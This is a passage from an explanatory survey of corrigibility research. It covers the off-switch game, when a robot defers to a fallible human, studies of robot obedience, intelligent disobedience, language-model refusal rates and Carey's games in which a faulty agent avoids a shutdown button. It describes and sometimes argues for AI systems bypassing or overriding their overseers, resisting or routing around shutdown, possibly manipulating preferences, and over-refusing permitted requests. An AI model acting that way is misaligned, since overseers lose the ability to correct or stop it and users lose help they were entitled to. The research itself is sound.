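If u is negative, the alternative is to switch itself off, and Δ = uπ(u). In both cases Δ is at most zero, and it reaches zero only if H is sure to make the right choice. (The printed paper swaps these two cases. Read literally, its formula would make Δ at least zero for any H, which would contradict the result it is there to prove.)

If R is certain that acting is worth +10, it expects 10 from acting and 10(1 − e) from deferring to H, who errs with probability e. R will bypass her if there is any chance that she will err. If she never errs, the two moves are equally good, so even a slight penalty for waiting would lead R to bypass her.

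In this model, R shares H's goals but ignores her order because it believes she can only have given it by mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the human signals her preference and the robot uses a machine learning model to estimate her utilities from the signal. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If she is not, it has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities.

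### Deference and the value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the reasoning behind their theorem is exactly analogous to a classic result that I. J. Good proved in 1967: a person who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information before she chooses. She can still make the choice she would have made without it, and she will switch only if the information makes another choice look better. In the off-switch game, R learns from H's answer whether Uₐ is positive or negative. In the worked example, that knowledge raises R's expected reward from 4 to 8, so it is worth 4 to R.

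Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates the point with an example from Russell. A personal assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −40 to 60 to her, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Neth then makes Rob more confident that the booking is good by changing the range to −10 to 90. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob should still ask, but the advantage has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

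However, Neth argues that deferring differs from learning. A person who learns something keeps all her options, but a robot that defers gives up the option of hearing "no" and going ahead anyway. Losing that option matters when Alice can be wrong, whereas if her answer were always right, Rob would never want to go ahead after a "no".

Suppose Rob is in the more confident position and Alice's answer is misleading 2% of the time, since she might misspeak or deceive herself about what she wants, or Rob might mishear her. Deferring is now worth about 39.7, less than the 40 from booking at once. If Rob could listen to her and then decide, it would book even if she said "no", because the booking would still be worth about 2.8 on average. Listening therefore doesn't lower Rob's expected payoff, as Good's theorem requires, but it doesn't help Alice either. The theorem gives an agent a reason to hear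 an objection, but the agent needs a further reason to act on it.

### When the human makes mistakes

The worked example shows how much error an uncertain R will tolerate. Suppose H gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. R then gets the benefit of a good action only when she correctly approves it, and suffers the harm of a bad one when she wrongly approves it:

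0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

Acting is still worth 4, so R does better by deferring only when H's error rate e is below 1/3. If H errs one time in ten, deferring is worth 6.8 and R asks her. If she errs four times in ten, deferring is worth 3.2 and R acts without asking her, even though she is right six times in ten.

The same calculation works for any belief under which acting beats switching off. Let G be the average contribution of good outcomes to the value of acting and L the average contribution of bad ones, so that acting is worth G − L. Deferring is worth G(1 − e) − Le, which is greater when e is less than L/(G + L). This gives the highest error rate at which R still defers:

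| R's belief about the action | G | L | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.8, otherwise −20 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| Anything from −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| +10 with probability 0.99, otherwise −20 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2.0% |
| Anything from −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Certainly +10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The more confident R is that the action is good, the less error it tolerates. Neth derives the 1.2% error rate and points out that calling it unrealistic is no defence, because however rarely people send misleading signals, a sufficiently confident robot will stop deferring to them.

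Bypassing a person is not always wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler "a big red off switch". What the car should do is very clear, and a toddler could hardly understand a fault in its driving or respond sensibly to one. They add that this argument rests on the child's limited reasoning and clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. In an example Hadfield-Menell gave Filan, a competent adult suddenly has to take over from a self-driving car. She needs time to work out what is happening on the road, and until then she may drive worse than the car would by following its best guess.

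R calculates Δ from its estimate of how often H errs, which may differ from her actual error rate. A car that mistakes a capable adult for someone with a toddler's judgement will therefore bypass her as readily as it would a toddler. She can't correct the estimate by using the switch, because the game ends once R has acted.

### A human who errs more when less is at stake

A constant error rate treats H as equally likely to go wrong over a trifle and over a disaster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also study a noisily rational H, who lets the action go ahead with probability

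π(Uₐ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Uₐ/β)).

With β = 1, she approves an action worth 3 about 95% of the time, an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 0.1 about 52% of the time. She stops actions that do the same amounts of harm at the same rates. With β = 3, she approves an action worth 3 only about 73% of the time. As β approaches zero she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit her decision becomes a coin toss.

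They also assume that R's belief is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its mean, μ, is R's average estimate of what the action is worth. Its standard deviation, σ, measures how uncertain R is. Their main result for this case is a formula for the deference incentive:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

In this formula, π′ is the slope of π, which measures how much more likely H is to approve the action if it is worth slightly more. E[π′] is the average slope over R's belief. Pr(C) is the probability of a correction C, in which H overrides what R would have done by itself, and |μ| is the absolute value of the mean.

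The derivation starts from a standard identity. If U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and f is a smooth function, then

E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)].

Putting π in place of f gives the value of deferring, μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. The rest depends on what R would otherwise do.

If μ is zero or more, R would act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ gives Δ = σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]). A correction here means that H presses the switch, which she does with probability 1 − E[π].

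If μ is negative, R would switch itself off, which is worth 0, so there is nothing to subtract and Δ = σ²E[π′] + μE[π] = σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π]. In this case, a correction means that H tells R to go ahead with an action it would have dropped, which happens with probability E[π].

Both cases give the formula above. The printed proof assigns the two cases to the wrong signs of μ, but its final formula is correct.

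The term |μ|Pr(C) is R's expected loss if H's corrections were as random as the faulty fuse. The term σ²E[π′] is what R gains because they are not random, and it grows with R's uncertainty and with how closely H's decisions follow the value of the action. If H were on average more likely to stop better actions than worse ones, E[π′] would be negative and R would never defer to her.

For a noisily rational H, E[π′] equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. π(1 − π) is close to zero when H is almost certain to approve or refuse. R therefore gains little from asking H when it can already predict the answer, or when β is large and the answer is mostly noise.

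The formula does not directly show where R stops deferring, because E[π′] and Pr(C) themselves depend on μ, σ and β. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact boundary as a preliminary to their work on games with several agents. With a normal belief and a noisily rational H, Δ is zero or more exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

Suppose that μ = 1 and β = 1. If σ = 2, the threshold is 4/2 = 2, which is above 1, so R defers. If σ = 1, the threshold is 1/2, and R acts without asking. Calculating the two terms of the earlier formula numerically gives the same answer:

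| σ | Threshold | σ²E[π′] | μ × Pr(C) | Δ | R's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.562 | 0.352 | 0.210 | Defers |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 | Acts at once |

H would switch R off about a third of the time in both cases. When σ is 2, the actions she stops are worth about −0.60 on average, so R's expected reward is higher if she can intervene. When σ is 1, the actions she stops are worth about +0.41 on average, so R's expected reward is higher if she cannot. With a perfectly rational H, Δ would be positive in both cases, at about 0.40 when σ is 2 and 0.08 when σ is 1.

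The proof by Agrawal and colleagues is short. If μ is positive, Δ is minus the average of U/(1 + exp(U/β)). This fraction is the product of two factors, exp(−U/(2β)) and

U / (exp(U/(2β)) + exp(−U/(2β))).

Multiplying a bell curve by exp(−U/(2β)) gives the same bell curve, scaled by a positive constant and with its centre moved down by σ²/(2β). The remaining factor has equal and opposite values at U and −U, so its average is zero when the moved curve is centred on zero, which happens when μ = σ²/(2β). Δ is negative if μ is larger, because positive values of U then have more weight, and positive if μ is smaller.

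The same analysis applies when the mean is negative, because reversing the sign of every possible value leaves Δ unchanged. The only difference is that when R won't defer, it acts without asking if the mean is far above zero and switches itself off without asking if the mean is equally far below zero. In the second case, H may lose an action she would have wanted.

The threshold is proportional to the square of σ, so R quickly becomes less likely to defer as it grows more certain. Halving σ cuts the threshold to a quarter. With μ = 1 and β = 1, R stops deferring once σ falls below about 1.41. Making H less reliable has a weaker effect, since doubling β only halves the threshold. As β approaches zero, the threshold rises without limit, which agrees with the theorem that an uncertain R always defers to a rational H.

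### Beliefs that are not normal

Few real beliefs follow a normal distribution. The worked example has only two possible values, and a robot might well believe there is a large chance of a small benefit and a tiny chance of a catastrophe. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) set out to drop both the assumption of a normal belief and the particular formula for H's errors.

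Wängberg and colleagues also objected that the original analysis was not fully game-theoretic, because game theory assumes rational players and H was not one. They instead treated an H who errs as a rational player whose reward function is sometimes reversed. If H is right with probability p, she maximises her true reward with probability p and minimises it with probability 1 − p. Chance decides which reward function H has, and R cannot see which it is. When H has the reversed one, she and R have exactly opposed interests, so Wängberg and colleagues describe the game as non-cooperative, even though R is still trying to benefit the real H.

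In this version, R's choice depends on five numbers:

- p⁺, the probability that the action is good, meaning worth zero or more. The probability that it is bad is p⁻ = 1 − p⁺.
- v⁺, its average value if it is good.
- v⁻, its average value if it is bad, which is a negative number.
- r⁺, the probability that H decides correctly if the action is good.
- r⁻, the probability that she decides correctly if it is bad.

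Acting is worth p⁺v⁺ + p⁻v⁻. Deferring is worth p⁺r⁺v⁺ + p⁻(1 − r⁻)v⁻, because H lets good actions through when she is right and bad ones through when she is wrong. Acting is therefore better than deferring when

p⁺(1 − r⁺)v⁺ + p⁻r⁻v⁻ > 0.

The positive part is the benefit R would lose through mistaken refusals, and the negative part is the harm that H would correctly prevent. (The condition printed in the paper has −r⁺ in place of 1 − r⁺. Neither part could then be positive, so R would never prefer to act.)

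H can err by refusing good actions or by allowing bad ones, and the two errors do not affect R's decision equally. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, so acting without asking is worth 4 on average. An easy-going H wrongly refuses only 10% of good actions but allows half of the bad ones. Deferring to her is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 5.2, so R asks. A cautious H catches 90% of bad actions but also refuses half of the good ones. Deferring to her is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 3.6, which is less than 4, so R bypasses her. The cautious H is much better at preventing harm, but R is less willing to defer to her because it expects most of the actions she refuses to be good.

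The five averages in Wängberg and colleagues' result are enough to calculate the value of deferring only if H's chance of being right, among good actions and among bad ones, does not depend on how good or bad the action is. They present the result without this condition, as complete for any belief and any pattern of errors. A noisily rational H breaks the condition because she errs mostly on actions whose utility is close to zero. For μ = 1, β = 1 and σ = 2, the value of deferring calculated from the five averages is about 1.04, while the true value is about 1.21. For such an H, R must use the full average, E[π(Uₐ)Uₐ], which is correct for any belief and any policy but does not reduce to a few numbers.

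### The cost of too much uncertainty

Uncertainty makes R defer, so a designer could try to make R as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in a model where a designer programs R for a customer she has never met. The designer knows how Uₐ varies among customers, for instance from market research, and each customer gives R a noisy indication of her own Uₐ. The designer can make R more uncertain by programming it to treat this indication as noisier than it is.

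In their calculations, the customer did best when R was as uncertain as the evidence justified. Raising σ further strengthened R's incentive to defer but, beyond a point, reduced the value R produced. They concluded that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct" and an underconfident one "will be ineffective".

The case of μ = 1 and β = 1 shows both errors. If the justified σ is 1, acting is worth 1 and deferring about 0.87, but an R programmed with σ = 2 will defer, so H loses about 0.13 on average through her own mistakes. If the justified σ is 2, deferring is worth 1.21, but an R programmed with σ = 1 will act at once, for an average of 1. The second error causes a larger loss here and also takes away H's chance to object.

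Excess uncertainty does more damage when R has more actions to choose from, and the designer must give up more value to get the same level of deference. One reason is that R needs to know something about what H wants in order to choose which action to propose. Suppose exactly one of several hotels suits Alice and is worth 10, while she would refuse all the others. A hint from her identifies the right one 90% of the time. A robot that follows the hint earns 9 on average, however many hotels there are. A robot that treats the hint as worthless and proposes a hotel at random earns an average of 5 if there are two hotels but only 1 if there are ten, because Alice's veto can only rule out a wrong hotel after the robot has proposed it. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors infer that incentives for oversight will probably be harder to create as AI systems make more complex decisions.

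The designer may not know β either. Hadfield-Menell discussed this problem with Filan and found it hard to say whether it is better to overestimate or underestimate H's competence. A robot that overestimates it will defer to her more often, which seems safer, but she then suffers the consequences of her own errors when the robot should have acted. If the robot underestimates her, it will bypass her when she would have been right.

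### Limits that the authors acknowledge

The model is deliberately simple. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which also represents many more complicated situations. They leave out any loss from disabling the switch, any second human and any uncertainty H might have about what R is planning. The last omission matters for a person who wants to challenge a decision, because H can only use her veto well if she knows what R proposes, and they assume she does.

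"The Off-Switch Game" notes an important limitation of its model, in which H's decision is R's only source of information about Uₐ. If R had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Suppose the R in the worked example could learn exactly what the action is worth by reading H's diary. It would then expect 8 without asking her. It also expects 8 from deferring to a rational H, but only 8 − 12e from deferring to one who errs. R would still be uncertain when it disabled the switch, so its uncertainty protects the switch only if R has no better way to resolve it.

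The game also leaves out R's influence on H. In the 2016 version of "The Off-Switch Game", Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study whether R might manipulate H. They expected the game's close link to the value of information to remove any reason for R to mislead H about her preferences. Neth notes, however, that Good's theorem assumes that learning does not change the learner's options or utilities. A proposal from R might change what H wants, and R could have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy, which it could do without disabling the off switch.

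The game also has only one decision, and R's belief about Uₐ matches the distribution from which Uₐ is drawn. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors left repeated decisions and errors in R's model to later work. The theorems concern what R expects, so they don't protect H if R's expectations are badly wrong. If R is certain that an action is worth +10 when it is really worth −20, it calculates that waiting can only lose reward, so it acts. H loses 20, although she would have pressed the switch if R had waited.

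In 2021 Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games like this one are above all a tool for analysis, and that programming current systems as solutions to them would not meaningfully reduce existential risk. He thought a system advanced enough to pose such a risk would need to track its uncertainty about human goals in ways that the inference methods of the time could not support.

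## Mistaken orders and the case for limited obedience, from 2017

In the off-switch game, R proposes one action and H can only approve or stop it. Most instructions tell an agent to do something, and people give many of them, so the agent can learn from earlier ones. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this case in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), and Hadfield-Menell described it to Filan as effectively an off-switch game with many rounds. They thought a self-driving car should certainly yield control to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

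### Orders as evidence

In their supervision model, H orders an action at every step and R then carries out whichever action it chooses. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, the measurable properties that H may care about. If a taxi route scores 2 for speed and 1 for smoothness, and H gives these features weights of 1 and 3, the route is worth 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 to her. R sees the features of every action but has to infer the weights, θ, from her orders. H is noisily rational, so the worse an action is for her, the less likely she is to order it. Milli and colleagues proved their results for a simplified version in which R's current choice doesn't affect the choices it faces later.

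They measured two things. R's obedience is the probability that it does what H ordered. The autonomy advantage, A, is the extra reward R expects to gain over following the order:

A = E[reward of R's action − reward of the action H ordered].

Whenever R obeys, the difference is zero, so A can be positive only if R sometimes disobeys.

Suppose H always prefers one of two drinks, and R begins by thinking tea and coffee equally likely. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and H orders the wrong one 20% of the time. A robot that follows every order earns 0.8 a day on average. A robot that infers her preference serves whichever drink she has ordered more often. If she orders coffee twice and then tea, the odds are still 4 to 1 that she prefers coffee, so on the third day it brings her coffee. Across all possible orders, this robot disobeys 16% of the time on the third day, and 80% of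 those decisions are right. It serves the right drink that day 89.6% of the time, so A is 0.096.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best R acts on its average estimate of θ, given the orders so far, and that its expected A is never negative. This is because R can always follow the order, and departs from it only when it expects to gain.

If H is rational, this R obeys every order, because any θ that fits her orders makes the latest order the best available action, and so does the average of those θs. If H sometimes errs, R will eventually learn θ well enough to recognise her errors, provided its prior did not rule out the true θ. Full obedience is therefore optimal only if H never gives a mistaken order.

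R's obedience falls as it learns. On the first day R has nothing but that day's order to go on, so it serves the drink she asks for. In the long run it knows which drink she likes and obeys only when she orders it:

| H's error rate | A on day 1 | A on day 3 | A in the long run | Obedience in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.096 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.048 | 0.4 | 60% |

An unreliable H gives R poorer evidence, so R gains more slowly at first, but R eventually has more of her mistakes to correct. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

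The off-switch game implied that R would stop deferring once it became confident enough. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), Hadfield-Menell said that a system that learns may therefore start out open to human control, but one can predict that "it should lose that incentive over time". He told Filan that people who know they are in such a game might choose early orders that give the system more information. H does not do this in the 2017 model, where her orders depend only on the current choice and on θ.

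### How the estimate affects obedience

The best R combines H's orders with its prior, which can take a lot of computation in a complex environment. Maximum likelihood, which takes less computation, ignores the prior and picks the θ that makes the observed orders most probable.

Suppose R starts out 95% sure that H prefers coffee, and she first orders tea. If she orders the wrong drink 20% of the time, the weights are 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for coffee and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for tea. The Bayesian R is still 83% sure that she prefers coffee, so it brings her coffee, while the maximum-likelihood R brings tea.

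Milli and colleagues prove that this holds in general when H is noisily rational. If any robot that acts on an estimate of θ would obey the first order, the maximum-likelihood robot obeys it too. The reason is that a single order looks most probable under weights that make it by far the best action. (Larger weights always make it a little more probable, so the designer has to cap their size.)

The exception is an order for something that no θ could make the best choice, called a dominated order. Suppose R can make a cold weak coffee, a medium one or a hot strong one, and it considers only heat and strength, both scored −1, 0 and 1 for the three cups respectively. Unless the two weights cancel exactly, one of the extremes is better than the medium cup. R will therefore treat every order for a medium coffee as a mistake, although many people like medium coffee.

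Maximum likelihood is also robust to a wrong β, the parameter for how much H errs. If the Bayesian R believed that she errs only 4% of the time, the weights after her first order would be 0.038 for coffee and 0.048 for tea, and it would bring tea, so its decision depends on a guess about her reliability. The maximum-likelihood R just counts orders, so it brings tea with either error rate. More generally, a wrong β multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number, so the best action stays the same.

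Later theory supports this result but shows that it is narrow. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that the noisily rational model tolerates any error in β, but proves that it tolerates none in the discount factor, which describes how much less H values later rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that a model that assumes a perfectly rational H tolerates no misspecification.

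People may also err in ways that no value of β describes. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person on a grid who goes to a nearby reward because she does not look far enough ahead to see a better one. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward cannot be much better. In simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

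### Missing and extra features

In their simulations, Milli and colleagues gave R ten actions to choose from, each with ten features, and set β to 2. They drew the features and H's weights from normal distributions. They then gave a maximum-likelihood R too many features or too few.

With extra, irrelevant features, R was more obedient than it would have been with the right ones, and A stayed positive and still reached its maximum in the long run. With features missing, R was less obedient than it should have been, and A could become negative, meaning H would have been better off with a robot that followed every order. Milli and colleagues warn that the autonomy advantage can easily turn into "rebellion regret".

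If a car's model of what passengers want includes only time and price, a passenger who asks for a slower road because it is better lit seems to be making a mistake. Extra features in the model give a robot more ways to make sense of a person's order, so it takes longer to conclude that the person is wrong and obeys in the meantime.

By a rough calculation, R can lack a good part of what H cares about in this set-up and still do better than blind obedience. H's own orders earn about two thirds of the best possible reward. Once R has learned the weights of the features it has, it earns about 76% of that maximum with six of the ten features, but only about 61% with four. However, these features all matter equally on average. A car that lacks the one feature that represents pedestrians will do much worse.

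Hadfield-Menell told the Future of Life Institute that people want an off switch less because of how an ideal robot would behave than because they can almost never explain every variable they care about. He thought that if a robot's objective covers only some of those variables, its designer should care more that it listens than that it optimises its estimates.

### Testing the model on the first ten orders

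Milli and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood robot's obedience to first orders to detect missing features. The test has four steps:

1. R obeys the first ten orders, whatever they are.
2. For each of the ten, R works out what it would have done if that had been the only order it had ever received.
3. R calculates the share of the ten that it would have obeyed. With the right features, this share should be close to one, as long as dominated orders are rare.
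4. If the share is clearly lower, R concludes that its features cannot explain what H wants and obeys every later order. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate.

In the simulations, this robot earned more than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and did equally well when none were missing. The ten obedient rounds do not reduce what R can gain per round in the long run.

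The test works best when R's model is very poor. If the model includes only one of the ten features, only the actions with the highest and lowest scores on that feature can be best according to the model. H chooses mostly by the other nine features, so her order will be one of those two actions only a little more than one time in five, and R will fail the test almost at once.

If R lacks only one feature, however, the test cannot detect the omission in this set-up. Three points on a plane form a triangle, and each corner is the farthest point in some direction. The same is true of four points in space, which form a tetrahedron, and of ten actions with nine random features. Each action is therefore the best one for some set of weights, so R can explain each order on its own and passes the test. R loses only about 5% of the best possible reward here, but the loss would be larger if H cared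 more about the missing feature than about the others.

Later experiments with robot arms took a different approach, making the robot learn less from a correction that its features could not explain. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), this reduced unintended learning when people's corrections were irrelevant to those features. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extended the method to demonstrations and found two limits. A robot with the wrong features may still explain a person's behaviour fairly well and mistake the remaining error for slight noise, so a single demonstration is not enough to show that the features are wrong. The method also can't tell whether the robot has the wrong features or the wrong model of the person.

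*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes missing features from incorrect ones but leaves the problem of incorrect features open. That problem matters for obedience because R should obey more if it lacks features, but may have reason to obey less if H is less reliable than R thought.

### The case for refusing some orders

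Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that strict obedience also limits what a machine can contribute to a team. Mirsky's example is a guide dog that refuses to step into the road when it sees a car that its blind handler cannot see.

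In the framework that Mirsky uses, a robot has a standing goal, such as keeping its handler safe, and works out both what the handler currently wants and how they plan to get it. It then checks the plan against both goals. If the plan conflicts with either, the robot can ask what the handler means, suggest another plan or, if necessary, override the command. For example, a guide robot might notice that a safe turn will later lead to a crossing the handler can't manage, and propose a different route straight away.

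The guide dog knows something that the person giving it orders does not, which is the reverse of the off-switch game. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this case. A leader proposes moves towards a goal, and a follower either carries out each move or blocks it. The leader can tell which moves reach the goal, but only the follower can tell which of the other moves are harmful. The follower gains 1 for blocking a harmful move and loses 1 for blocking any other, while the leader gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 if she comes to harm. If there is a safe path to the goal, the best play for both takes them there, even though the follower can block any move and gets no reward for arriving.

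If there is no path, the two can enter what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, where every harmless move leads only to more states with no way to the goal. The follower can keep gaining reward by blocking harmful proposals while the leader never reaches the goal. Their analysis assumes that the follower always recognises harm, and they warn that one that makes mistakes could be especially dangerous in a trap. If it misses one harmful proposal in a hundred, the leader has a 63% chance of coming to harm within a hundred such proposals.

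Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, measured how often obedience caused harm in a simulation where some commands were risky. A robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2% of the risky commands, and one that refused above a fixed level of estimated risk caused harm on 25.8%. A trained agent caused harm on only 0.5%, but it refused about 19 times per episode, and 78% of its refusals were justified. The fixed rule led to about 11 refusals per episode, of which 91% were justified. With unfamiliar simulated users and disturbances such as noisier risk estimates, four trained agents caused harm on 8% to 11% of risky commands and refused 26 to 31 times per episode, up from between 14 and 17.

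Kuzmenko and Shvai also asked 54 people to rate written scenarios on a seven-point scale. Trust averaged 2.84 when the robot complied and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative. But every request was clearly risky, so the ratings do not show how people react when a robot refuses a sensible order.

Language models often refuse requests they arguably should help with. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview write requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed without authority, or that allowed a justified exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates against families. Eighteen model configurations refused 75.4% of these requests. The models engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases but tended to decline anyway. The study excluded requests for help with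 a complaint or a legal challenge, so the refusal rate does not show whether the models would help someone contest a rule by regular means.

Models are better at refusing orders that are plainly wrong. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes tests in which most models refused more than 90% of requests that openly violated the laws of war, but calls this ability fragile because real misuse is rarely so easy to recognise.

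Too much obedience also causes problems. In the 2018 interview, Hadfield-Menell gave two Microsoft products as examples. Clippy, an assistant from the 1990s, always went away when told to, but it asked so often whether people wanted help that it became a joke. Tay, a chatbot, was so responsive to its users that a group of them radicalised it. He considered excessive obedience a fairly mild failure compared with catastrophic risks, but he expected companies to reduce it because customers dislike it.

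### Who decides that a refusal was warranted

In the 2017 model, R decides whether to obey an order using its own estimate, and it also runs the test meant to show whether that estimate is any good. Mirsky proposes that human designers keep ultimate control over when a machine may override someone, but this leaves open what the user can do. At the lowest level of Mirsky's autonomy scale where a tool can disobey, the user can accept or reject its corrections. Yet the example of disobedience at that level is a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion.

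Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, give the user more say. They argue that a machine must always give reasons for refusing, and that people should be able to override some refusals but not others:

| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Making a sandwich when there is no food in the house | No |
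| Unsafe for the user | A risky operation that a surgeon considers necessary | Yes |
| Unsafe for others | Work that endangers people near an industrial robot | No |
| Harmful to the machine | Driving a taxi off-road | In an emergency |
| Illegal, unethical or antisocial | Making an illegal U-turn, or sending phishing emails | Yes |
| Inefficient | Cleaning a floor that another robot will clean later | In an emergency |

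To override a refusal, the user has to show that she has the authority and accept liability for what follows. If the machine objected on legal or ethical grounds, the two must also go through a structured dialogue about its reasons. The table follows the paper in listing the surgeon's case as unsafe for the user, although the danger is to a patient. The categories are hard to separate in other cases too. Phishing emails harm other people, but Slavkovik and colleagues class the refusal to send them as an ethical one, so a user who accepts liability could insist. They also place the guide dog among the cases where the human should have no choice, but their table lets users override a refusal made for the user's safety. The classification of a refusal therefore determines whether anyone can challenge it, and in their scheme the machine makes that classification first.

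A machine's own rules can also conflict. The planning program in *R-HTN* (2026) can disobey commands that conflict with its directives, but when two directives apply at once, it picks one arbitrarily.

AI companies have mostly answered the question in their own favour. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command. When instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict, the model follows the one with the higher authority. In *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith put being "broadly safe" first, which chiefly means not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may still decline a task. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, it should then act as a "transparent conscientious objector", which means it must make clear that it is not helping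 but need not say why. Slavkovik and colleagues would not consider that enough, and a user who is given no reason will find it hard to contest the refusal.

Some people would prefer a model that simply obeys. A comment in the online discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports the argument that a model with its own long-term goals can more easily conclude that it ought to subvert human control for the greater good. hadad (2026), in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, makes the narrower proposal of limiting how agents refuse, and objects to agents that lock people out of their own systems or write notes to stop other agents from finishing the task. Under this proposal, an agent that refuses should stop and say so, and the provider should decide on any further action, such as closing an account.

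A chain of command and a rule against illegal orders both leave some cases unsettled. In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, Davidson (2026) points out that if AI refuses illegal orders, much depends on how someone translates the law into instructions for it, and that lawful orders can also have intolerable results. His hard cases include chains of command that are too slow or unclear. They also include orders that go against the goals of the people who give them, which Milli and colleagues studied. In their model, H can dispute R's judgement only by giving another order, which R again weighs as evidence and may disobey.

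## Errors in the agent's own objective, and overrides that do not depend on it, from 2017

People most need a working off switch when the machine is badly built. The deference theorems apply to an R that is unsure what H wants but reasons correctly about it, and a badly built R may not reason correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a series of small games to show how one programming error can affect an agent that learns its objective from people.

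### A plus sign in place of a minus

In Carey's games, as in the supervision model, H gives an order at each step and R decides whether to follow it. R can take a safe action, worth 1 to H, or a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. Only H knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half. R assumes that H gives the right order at least 99% of the time, so a correctly built R follows her orders.

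In 10% of cases, however, the reward function contains a sign error and R maximises 2 + 52θ. For this R, the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and the safe action is worth only 1. It starts out as uncertain about θ as the correct R, but this uncertainty gives it no reason to obey an order to take the safe action, because it treats the order as a mistake whatever it believes about θ.

| R's reward function | θ | Probability | Most that H can get |
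|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | 1 |
| Faulty | 0 | 5% | 2 |
| Faulty | 1 | 5% | −50 |

In the last row, H loses 2.5 on average, and no outcome of the game is worth more than 2. Even if she always gives the best order, her average is −1.05.

Carey then adds a shutdown button. After R chooses the risky action but before it takes effect, H can order R to shut down, which is worth 0. The faulty R carries on because its estimate of 2 or 54 is higher than 0, so the average is still −1.05.

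The result changes if programmers hard-code R to shut down whenever H orders it, whatever R calculates. H can then order the safe action and, if R starts on the risky one anyway, order it to shut down. This works even when R is faulty, because the shutdown does not depend on the part of R that contains the error. A correct R earns her 1 and a faulty one earns her 0, so her average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. She can raise it to 1.45 by ordering the risky action when θ is 0 and letting R finish.

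The override stops working if R can avoid the point where H can press the button. In the next game, a third action lets R reach the same payoff by another route. The faulty R takes this route because H might press the button by mistake, and R expects to lose 2 or 54 if it is shut down. The loss of 50 then recurs, and no set of orders gives H a positive average payoff.

### Two payments that fail

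A designer might respond by rewarding R for shutting down. Carey (2018), in the published version of the paper, sets this reward at 100. The faulty R now goes to the button and shuts down, but so does the correct one, because no other action is worth as much to it. Shutdown is worth 0 to H, so the average value she receives is 0.

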